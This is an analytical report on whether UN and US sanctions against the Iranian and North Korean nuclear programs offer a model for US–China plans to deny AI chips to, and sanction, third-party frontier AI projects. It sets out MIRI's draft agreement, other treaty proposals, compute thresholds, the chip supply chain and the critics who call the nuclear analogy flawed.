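# Iran and North Korea sanctions as a model for stopping third-party AI projects, and where the comparison fails

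## What were the sanctions on Iran and North Korea meant to do?

The United Nations, the United States, the European Union and other governments have used sanctions on trade, finance and travel to try to keep Iran and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States had already sanctioned both countries on its own for decades when the main UN sanctions began in 2006. All the great powers, including China and Russia, voted for the UN sanctions.

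The sanctions now come up in debates about artificial intelligence because rival powers agreed on them. Some proposals would have the United States and China jointly prevent any other country or company from building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The two powers would withhold the necessary goods from third-party AI projects (those outside their agreement), impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force. This report calls such an arrangement joint suppression. It has never existed, and the closest precedent is the great powers' response to the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs.

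### Fissile material and the rules around it

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile materials, neither of which can be mined. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the kind of atom a bomb requires. Enrichment raises that share, which is hard because the different kinds of uranium atom are chemically the same and differ only slightly in weight. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a separate plant must then extract it from the dangerously radioactive spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both routes take large installations, specialized equipment and years of work. Knowledge has been a much weaker barrier. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear program at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, recounts in the magazine Asterisk how quickly bomb-making knowledge escaped secrecy, and he identifies the two materials as the limiting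 factor.

A plant for making reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Kerr's *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran* gives this as the reason Iran's enrichment program worried other governments, although Iran described it as peaceful.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share them, and all other members promised not to acquire them. In return, the unarmed members got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise, with no deadline, that the armed ones would negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty has 191 signatories. It allows them a wide range of peaceful nuclear work, which may include enrichment, so a government can follow the rules and still come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

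The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with the treaty. Each member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement, which lets the agency's inspectors verify that nuclear material and facilities are used only for peaceful purposes. According to the teaching text *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*, inspectors who find a breach report it to the agency's Director General, who informs a Board of Governors representing 35 states, and the Board takes the case to the UN. The agency itself can do little more than suspend a country's assistance or membership rights. Inspectors can also miss undeclared sites, because under a basic agreement the government declares which sites they will see. In the 1990s the agency learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program despite its agreement. A stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, followed,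 but it binds only states that volunteer for it, about 140 at the time Robichaud wrote.

The UN Security Council is responsible for enforcement. It has 15 members and can impose sanctions, authorize war and issue orders that bind every state, whereas the larger General Assembly can only recommend. The Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a resolution, so it can act against a nuclear program only when none of the five chooses to protect that program.

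### North Korea: from missile parts to seafood

North Korea was once a party to the treaty. In 1994 it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of reactors, but it pursued enrichment in secret. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty a month later. On 9 October 2006 it said it had tested a nuclear weapon.

The Council answered within five days. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2006) carries the full text of resolution 1718, which all 15 members supported. The Council ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and its missile program "in a complete, verifiable and irreversible manner." It barred all states from selling the country tanks, warplanes, warships and missiles, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. States also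 had to freeze the assets of people and organizations behind the weapons programs and keep designated individuals from traveling. The Council called on governments to inspect cargo going to and from North Korea. China voted in favor but said at the meeting that it did not approve of the inspections.

In 2009 the Council added a panel of experts, independent investigators who reported on breaches until a Russian veto ended their mandate in April 2024. For about a decade the sanctions mainly covered weapons, the goods for making them, and the people and banks involved. In 2016 and 2017, after more tests, the Council extended them to the wider economy. The banned exports came to include statues, according to the table of measures kept by the United Nations committee that oversees them. The Council banned exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood on 5 August 2017, according to Uppsala University's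 *North Korea*, a chronology of the resolutions, and added textiles in September. In December, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* capped North Korea's crude oil imports at 4 million barrels a year and refined petroleum at 500,000. It also banned the sale of industrial machinery and metals to the country, and required governments to send North Korean workers home within two years, because their wages earned foreign currency for the state.

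### Iran: from centrifuges to oil

Iran never left the treaty, and it has always denied wanting a bomb. In 2002 opponents of the government revealed enrichment sites that Iran had not reported. After inspectors failed to get satisfactory answers, the IAEA's Board took the matter to the Security Council in February 2006. In July the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737.

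The sanctions described in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) were narrow. States had to stop supplying anything that could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing, missiles that might carry a warhead, or heavy-water projects, which involve a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium. They also had to freeze the assets of named people and organizations. The Council exempted equipment for light-water reactors, the ordinary kind used in nuclear power plants, and ready-made fuel for them. It also promised to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment.

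By June 2010 Iran had instead enriched some uranium to 20 percent, far above what ordinary power reactors use, and had admitted to building another enrichment plant near the city of Qom. The Council then adopted resolution 1929, which barred sales of heavy weapons to Iran, forbade it to work on missiles capable of carrying nuclear warheads, and penalized 41 more people and organizations, including banks and the national shipping line (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran*, 2010). The vote was 12 to 2 with one abstention; Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated a fuel exchange with Iran, opposed it. All five permanent members voted yes, as Crail noted for the Arms Control Association.

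The sanctions that did the most economic damage came from outside the UN. The United States had sanctioned Iran since 1979, and in 1996 Congress authorized secondary sanctions, which are penalties on outsiders who trade with the target. European governments objected and went to court. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Getting the Balance Right*, judge that the American sanctions did little or nothing to change Iran's policies, because Iran could trade with Europe and Asia instead. They think the UN resolutions made the difference by giving European governments the legal and political cover to join in. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States began threatening to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. Over the next three years Iran's crude exports fell by more than half, and the government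 had only limited use of about $120 billion that it held abroad.

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU. Iran cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 percent, shut down two thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that do the enriching), gave up the means to produce plutonium and accepted unusually intrusive inspections. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which included a clause known as snapback. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* explains that any party to the deal may notify the Council of a serious breach, and that the old sanctions then return automatically unless the Council votes within 30 days to continue the relief. Iran's allies on the Council therefore could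 not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning, as they could with new sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and most of the Council holds that the sanctions came back that September, though Russia and China do not accept this.

### Denial and coercion

Sanctions can slow a program or make it impossible by denying it the goods it needs, or they can coerce a government into giving up the program by penalizing it until it does. The UN Security Council wanted both. In the preamble to resolution 1737, it said it was determined to "persuade" Iran to comply "and also to constrain Iran's development of sensitive technologies." It used nearly the same words in 2010.

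The bans on nuclear and missile goods were meant to deny Iran and North Korea the items themselves. The Security Council used the same two lists of controlled technology for both countries. Keeping the items out requires diligent customs officers everywhere. Argentina voted for resolution 1718 but then said it had no plans to legislate controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

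The ban on selling luxury goods to North Korea was meant to coerce the people who decide whether to build warheads by making their lives less pleasant. The banned goods weren't needed for the weapons themselves. Europe's refusal to buy Iran's oil was also coercive, since it made the nuclear program very expensive to continue without keeping any centrifuge parts out of the country.

Bans on North Korean coal and seafood exports are harder to classify, but if they were going to work, it would mostly have been through coercion, by hurting the country until its leaders reconsidered. The Council justified them as a way to deprive the program of money, which would make them a form of denial. In 2010 it had likewise noted a "potential connection" between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear funding. But governments choose what to cut when money runs short. In the same resolution that capped North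 Korea's oil imports, the Council deplored the country's spending on missiles while 41 percent of its people were undernourished. A government with those priorities will presumably cut the missiles last.

Denial and coercion fail in different ways. Denial can work even if the government never changes its mind, because a program stalls without parts. But it can fail if even one supplier is willing to provide them, or if the target learns to make them at home. Coercion can work despite some smuggling, but it requires a believable promise to lift the sanctions if the target complies, because a leader who expects the same punishment either way has no reason to comply.

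Governments that voted for the same resolution sometimes wanted different things from it. France's ambassador said in 2010 that the new measures would slow Iran's program and give diplomacy more time. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the new UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran* stressed how they would hurt Iran's leadership. Brazil, which voted against the 2010 measures, expected them to harm ordinary Iranians and delay a settlement. China's representative had told the Council in 2006 that sanctions were only a means of getting Iran to return to negotiations. Supporters could agree on what to ban without agreeing on why, which made the resolutions easier to pass but made it harder to judge afterward whether they had worked.

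### The outcomes

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and Millar and colleagues estimate that it had nearly three dozen weapons by mid-2019. The main sanctions came after the first test, so they could at most have kept the arsenal small or persuaded the government to give it up, which it has not done. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in 2015, and IAEA reports found it in compliance for about three years. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran resumed the work the deal had prohibited, and Israel and the United States later carried out strikes on Iran. In March 2026 France's delegate told the Council that secrecy surrounded an Iranian stock of 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several weapons.

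Analysts disagree about how much of this the sanctions caused. Millar and colleagues treat the 2015 deal as a success for sanctions combined with incentives, and they blame the failure in North Korea partly on lax enforcement in China and an elaborate network of front companies. But by their own account, the same kind of offer to Iran failed under President Ahmadinejad and succeeded after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation. The deal could be credited to the sanctions, for creating demand for such a candidate, or to the voters. Iran also kept developing missiles and supporting armed groups abroad whether or not sanctions were in force. Robichaud, in Asterisk, grants that sanctions have "a mixed record with hard cases" but argues that the prospect of them has deterred other states. If he is right, Iran and North Korea are an unrepresentative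 sample, because governments that gave up under the threat of sanctions were never sanctioned.

However that dispute is settled, the comparison with AI works only if AI resembles the nuclear case in four respects. First, nuclear programs need fissile material, which is scarce and takes rare equipment to produce. Second, their progress is partly visible. Inspectors can measure declared stocks of uranium and seismic stations can detect tests, although the plant at Qom was revealed only in 2009. Third, the goods on the control lists had modest commercial value, so suppliers gave up little by refusing to sell them. Petrochemical equipment was an exception, and the Council noted in 2010 that it has much in common with some nuclear equipment. Fourth, great powers were willing to act against the target, and for some years these included all five governments that could have vetoed the sanctions.

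## Who proposes to stop third-party AI projects, and by what means?

The most detailed plan for jointly suppressing third-party AI projects comes from staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who first wanted to restrain the two leading powers themselves. MIRI is an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The plan's drafters believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could escape human control and cause human extinction. They want every developer to stop short of it until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. The plan covers third parties because a halt by the leaders would give everyone else time to catch up.

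### Why a pause would need enforcing abroad

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not restrict anyone else, they write, the next developer would likely catch up "in a couple of years."

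These figures describe how far other developers trailed the best models of 2025, not when anyone would reach superintelligence. The drafters admit that the distance from the current frontier to superintelligence is unclear. Other developers might also catch up more slowly once a pause began, because they would have no new models from the leaders to learn from. But even a five-year gap would be far shorter than the halt MIRI wants. A pause of decades therefore needs some way of stopping third parties, which a one-year pause could perhaps do without.

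Scher and colleagues expect persuasion to prevent most third-party AI projects. They think nearly all states would join a coalition led by the United States and China, partly because of the two countries' influence and partly because other governments would come to understand the danger. They believe a sufficiently worried coalition could suppress AI development in the remaining states enough that it posed no threat. They offer little evidence for this beyond the two countries' influence, and the record on North Korea gives some reason to doubt it.

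### The MIRI agreement

Any country could join the agreement, but an Executive Council would run it. The Council's founding members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others. It would set policy and the budget, appoint the head of a technical body, approve surprise inspections and have the power to amend the agreement. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto anything the technical body does. Other countries in the agreement could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them.

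The drafters compare this Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors. That board is much larger, so the Council might more closely resemble the permanent membership of the UN Security Council if it had two members instead of five. Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI and that a small Council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes.

The agreement's central rule bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a chip. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above this limit, including V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The drafters set the limit low on purpose. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year, so a limit that looks safe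 now would allow much more capable models later. Their precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require permission, while smaller runs are unrestricted. To get permission, the developer must hand over its training code and give the technical body supervised access to its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the site, must then approve the run in writing. A university in Brazil would need approval from both countries to train a medium-sized model, unless the project qualified for an exemption, such as one for medical technology.

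Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are, so the agreement forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. That many chips would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. Member states have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a declared facility. The owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work.

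The agreement also bans research into more efficient ways of training AI, because that research would let developers do more with their remaining chips. The drafters say they dislike this ban but consider it unavoidable.

Much of the proposed inspection system is borrowed from nuclear safeguards. The IAEA already monitors declared nuclear facilities with cameras, sensors and tamper-evident seals, and Scher and colleagues want similar equipment in data centers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors, but Taiwan's disputed status makes it awkward to include in a treaty that China helps to run. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

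### What happens to a country that stays out

A country outside the agreement would lose its supply of AI chips. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would carry a presumption of denial. The same rules would apply to the machines that make AI chips. Members would also need authorization to sell non-members other advanced chips, a category that includes the processors in ordinary smartphones.

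The proposal lists several export controls as precedents. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exporting countries restrict sales of technology that could help a weapons program. During the Cold War, a Western committee known as CoCom coordinated an embargo on the Communist countries that covered semiconductors as well as nuclear materials. More recently, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them.

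Refusing to sell chips to non-members denies them hardware, but the drafters also count on it to persuade governments to join. Only members may make AI chips or own large numbers of them, so a government that wants a modern AI industry has a reason to sign. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a comparable reward, help with nuclear power. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could withdraw this access too.

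Under the MIRI agreement, selling chipmaking machines requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, even when the buyer is another member. The drafters worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious precedent. A government that wants to withdraw must give a year's notice and, during that year, give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to enforcement afterward.

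The drafters cite resolution 1718 as the precedent for punishing a country that has already withdrawn, though they concede that the punishment failed to stop North Korea. They mention stronger safeguards that negotiators might add, such as chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license, but leave these out of the draft.

The MIRI agreement's definitions treat any unauthorized AI development that breaks its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. Iran could call its enrichment peaceful, and governments spent years arguing about whether to believe it. Under the agreement, exceeding the limit would settle the question of intent, which would make enforcement faster. The rule would also be harsh on a country that exceeded the limit only to build a better translation program.

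Under the agreement, if export controls fail, the coalition applies pressure through trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or immediately in an emergency, any member may disrupt the project by means ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on the chips. Scher and colleagues give Iran as their main example here, since it has faced UN sanctions, sabotage of its centrifuges and, in June 2025, Israeli and American airstrikes.

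Russia, Britain and France could each have vetoed the UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Under the MIRI agreement, however, an appeal to the Security Council is only one of several options, so those three governments would lose that control unless the United States and China let them onto the Executive Council. The Executive Council reviews any disruptive action afterward and may penalize a member that went too far. But if it can act only by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

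The drafters write that precedents show governments can carry out a measure, and that whether it would achieve its purpose is a separate question. They don't claim that the nuclear record proves their plan would succeed. This is a sensible way to use the comparison, but showing that the plan would work is the hardest part of the case for it, and that still depends on arguments about AI itself.

### The book authors' version

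The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a closely related draft called *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same limits on training and the same ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents, which is twice the figure Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in the book. It also assumes that members will deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, and it allows the same escalation from sanctions to force. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not policymakers and know little international law.

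The two drafts differ mainly in who governs. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft sets up an agency in which every member state has one vote at an annual conference. Its Executive Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region. The council decides most questions by majority, so the United States and China could vote together and still lose. If a government asks permission for a medium-sized training run and the agency neither answers nor requests more time within 30 days, the run may go ahead.

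Smaller countries would probably find this version easier to accept. The United States and China might not, because each would be letting other governments decide how it may use its own chips. The plan would need both powers' support to work, though strictly speaking it isn't joint suppression.

Both drafts include the same footnote, which credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states but lists four failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, left and acquired them too. The drafters think that even one superintelligence built outside their own treaty would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so four failures in half a century would be too many, even if that might be a decent result for nuclear weapons.

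They are therefore borrowing from a system that has not met the standard they set. They propose to strengthen it by requiring members of the AI agreement not only to refrain from helping outsiders, but also to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop them. It is doubtful that this would be enough to reduce four failures to none, since the great powers went at least that far against North Korea.

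### Keeping chips from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, borrows from nuclear nonproliferation but does not call for a worldwide halt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They would apply nonproliferation only to "rogue actors," meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They consider rogue actors too unpredictable to deter with threats, so they want to limit what those actors can do.

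Iran and North Korea would presumably qualify as pariahs under this plan, but India, France and the United Arab Emirates would not. The plan would leave those three countries' projects alone unless a great power found one alarming enough to sabotage, so it covers only a small share of possible third-party projects. Of these proposals, it is the closest to the nuclear sanctions in its choice of targets.

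Hendrycks and colleagues want "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." A company selling high-end chips would need a license naming the chips and the buyer. Officials would visit buyers to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use, and would confirm that discarded chips were out of use. Unlike uranium, chips can have some of the enforcement built in. Hendrycks and colleagues propose updating the software inside chips so that a chip can estimate its own location and shut down if it has crossed a forbidden border.

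They also want to keep model weights away from terrorists and from employees who might leak them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. They don't try to keep weights from rival superpowers, because they think that would take years, drive away foreign researchers and probably fail.

Developers of open-weight models pose a different problem, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can take them back once they have spread. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to release any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They base this proposal on the treaty against biological weapons rather than on anything nuclear.

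Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards its chips like fissile material, China will do the same out of self-interest. They recall that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country would have gained if they went missing. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid license and sends them illegally to China. The licensing system would therefore keep American chips away from China while encouraging China to adopt a similar system. Those aims may be compatible, since a government can resent an embargo and still want to keep its own chips from terrorists. Getting China to help enforce the American embargo against others would be harder.

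### Sharing the benefits

Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace," puts more weight on what outsiders would receive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes it as three commitments: participating states would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce its risks, share its benefits broadly, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, chiefly chips, to states that don't take part.

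The name comes from "Atoms for Peace," President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. O'Keefe borrows the bargain behind the nuclear regime as well as its export controls. A government is more likely to accept a ban on building frontier AI if it gets something in return, and more likely to believe the rules exist for safety if the countries that wrote them also regulate their own companies.

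Sharing doesn't remove the inequality, however. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that any scheme run by a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between them and everyone else. Critics have long said this about the nuclear regime. Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it is openly unequal, so inequality alone may not make such a scheme fail. But most of those countries had no bomb program to give up, whereas many governments already want an AI industry.

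### What can a poor comparison teach?

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics of such comparisons say the technologies are too different. A nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies dominate AI, software is harder to detect than uranium, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can be useful in three ways that don't depend on a close resemblance.

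The nuclear comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapt to AI. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, because serious people once considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Finally, it can help policymakers avoid mistakes. If a policy worked for uranium but would fail for software, it is useful to learn why.

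Hatz cites a warning from Boudreaux and colleagues that applies to joint suppression. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which nations would surrender atomic technology to an international organization. The Soviet Union rejected it, which Boudreaux and colleagues attribute to a suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. This suggests that the United States and China would have to agree on what they had to gain from mutual restraint before they could police anyone else's AI projects. A joint plan would at least avoid Baruch's mistake, since it would include the main rival, but the countries left out would resent it.

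Hatz is right that a comparison can be instructive even where the cases differ. That makes nuclear history worth studying, but it doesn't show that any particular nuclear policy would work for AI. Her selection of works may also make the comparison look slightly more useful than it is. She left out works that discussed the comparison but didn't examine a nuclear case in enough depth or recommend anything for AI, which probably removed some of the people who think it is useless. The works she describes mostly concern the first atomic bombs, the IAEA and the arms control treaties of the Cold War. Her account doesn't cover Iran or North Korea, where great powers tried to stop another country's program.

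### How far governments are from this

No government has adopted any of these plans. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, so they outlined what they call a hypothetical route in four stages. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, building on their 2024 agreement to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons. Next, they would set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before major training runs. They would then hold talks on limiting training, and finally make the full agreement, which includes denying chips to outsiders.

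In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The incident channel roughly fits the second stage of MIRI's route. It would let each government hear about the other's accidents, which requires much less trust than jointly deciding which other countries may train a large model.

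## What would play the part of fissile material in AI?

AI chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, and every proposal described above depends on withholding them. Whether that would work depends heavily on how many chips a project needs, because it looks very hard to get 100,000 but much easier to get 300.

### Why fissile material is a good chokepoint

Every nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, however clever the engineering, and physics sets a rough minimum amount. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind of atom a uranium bomb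 requires. These figures allow for losses during manufacturing, so they are a working rule rather than an exact minimum. But no engineer can reduce the requirement to a few grams, and each additional bomb takes more material, so limiting the material limits how many bombs can be built.

The great powers couldn't stop Iran just by refusing to sell it bomb material, though, because Iran enriched uranium itself. They tried to withhold the equipment instead, but a determined government can learn to build its own centrifuges, and Iran did. Any bomb would still need fissile material, but Iran could produce it without foreign suppliers.

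*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares an AI chip to a uranium centrifuge rather than to the uranium itself. The chip processes data as the centrifuge processes uranium. In this version of the analogy, a data center is the enrichment plant and the trained model is the bomb-grade uranium.

Anyone who has a trained model can copy it, which is impossible with 25 kilograms of uranium. A model also takes far fewer chips to run than to train. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and helped draft its agreement, puts the numbers at a handful to run and 10,000 or 100,000 to train. If he is right, a shortage of chips can stop a project before its model exists but is much less effective afterward.

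### The supply chain

Factories that make AI chips, called fabs, need lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips came from versions of one TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three fabs could run.

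The processor also needs a constant supply of numbers to work on. According to NVIDIA's data sheet, the memory in an H100 can deliver 3.35 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory is too slow for this, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two or three companies dominate that business, led by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. TSMC also does much of the packaging, the step that joins the processor and the memory stacks into a single unit.

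Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips but owns no chip factories. A typical chip has a processor printed in Taiwan with a Dutch machine, and memory from Korea. Japanese companies supply many of the materials and much of the other equipment.

Governments could intervene at several of these stages. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) considers controls on chip fabrication, chip distribution and customers' access to chips. Scher and colleagues would start with memory, processors and lithography machines.

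Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a registry of the best AI chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He proposes eventually turning American export controls into a treaty that lets states import these chips only if they accept inspections. The treaty could leave nearly all other electronics unregulated, since he and his co-authors estimate that the best AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips overall. AI chips are also easy to tell from smartphone processors because they have far more high-bandwidth memory and circuits specialized for multiplying large tables of numbers.

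A newcomer couldn't replace these suppliers quickly. Belfield writes that the existing supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that several of its near-monopolies have survived even though their high profits give others a strong incentive to compete. Barnett writes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon make AI chips without enormous fabs. A country starting from nothing would need much longer to build its own supply chain than a temporary embargo would have to last, but perhaps no longer than the decades-long pause that MIRI wants.

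### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website rates an H100 at 990 trillion FLOP a second, which agrees with the 989.4 trillion on Glenn K. Lockwood's reference page for the chip. (Nvidia's own data sheet shows 1,979 trillion, but only by counting a shortcut that skips half of the numbers when they are zeros.) No chip works at its peak speed throughout a training run, because it spends time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Suppose it manages 40 percent:

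990 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second

A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes:

3.96 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 3.42 × 10^21 FLOP

Dividing the size of a run by this number gives the number of chips. For a run at MIRI's limit:

10^24 ÷ (3.42 × 10^21) ≈ 292 chips

The same division works for larger runs. The prices below are based on $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025 and leave out the building and electricity.

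| Size of the run | H100s needed for 100 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the proposed limit) | about 290 | about $9 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29,000 | about $900 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 146,000 | about $4.6 billion |

A developer with fewer chips can compensate by running them for longer, just as a country with fewer centrifuges can enrich uranium for longer. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would together perform 6.34 × 10^15 FLOP a second, so they would need 158 million seconds, or about five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

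Scher and colleagues put this at two years because their assumptions are more favorable to the developer. They assume that the chips run at 50 percent of their peak and use a shorter number format, FP8, which doubles the peak. Together these make each chip two and a half times as productive, so a 100-day run at the limit takes about 117 chips. The treaty draft partly addresses the use of shorter formats. It counts operations in whichever way gives the higher total, so a developer couldn't claim that operations on shorter numbers were worth only half as much, but the shorter format would still let the developer finish the run sooner.

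None of these quantities is a significant quantity in the IAEA's sense. Too little uranium produces no nuclear explosion at all, which is why 25 kilograms is a useful number for an inspector. Hendrycks and colleagues compare computing power to the amount of fissile material in a bomb, which influences the size of the explosion, but a smaller training run still produces a model, only a weaker one. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how large a run would have to be to create a dangerous model. Their limit might be a sensible guess, but negotiators would have to keep revising it, while the requirements for a bomb don't change.

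### Is there anything to withhold?

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think the nuclear comparison fails here because AI has no excludable input, meaning one that its owners can keep other people from getting. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can obtain without them. They think enriched uranium and plutonium meet that test.

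They acknowledge that chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material and that a few companies dominate the supply, but they expect this dominance to be temporary. Chinese companies could learn to do the same work, and export controls give them a stronger financial reason to try. Expertise just short of the best is already spreading. Smuggling and more efficient training methods weaken the controls further. So they think a chip embargo gains time, and that the important question is how a government uses it.

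Writers on compute governance, who want to regulate AI through its hardware, reach the opposite conclusion. Ansari (2026) gives their usual reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: training runs need conspicuous infrastructure, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and computation is easy to measure. Belfield adds that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the many dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

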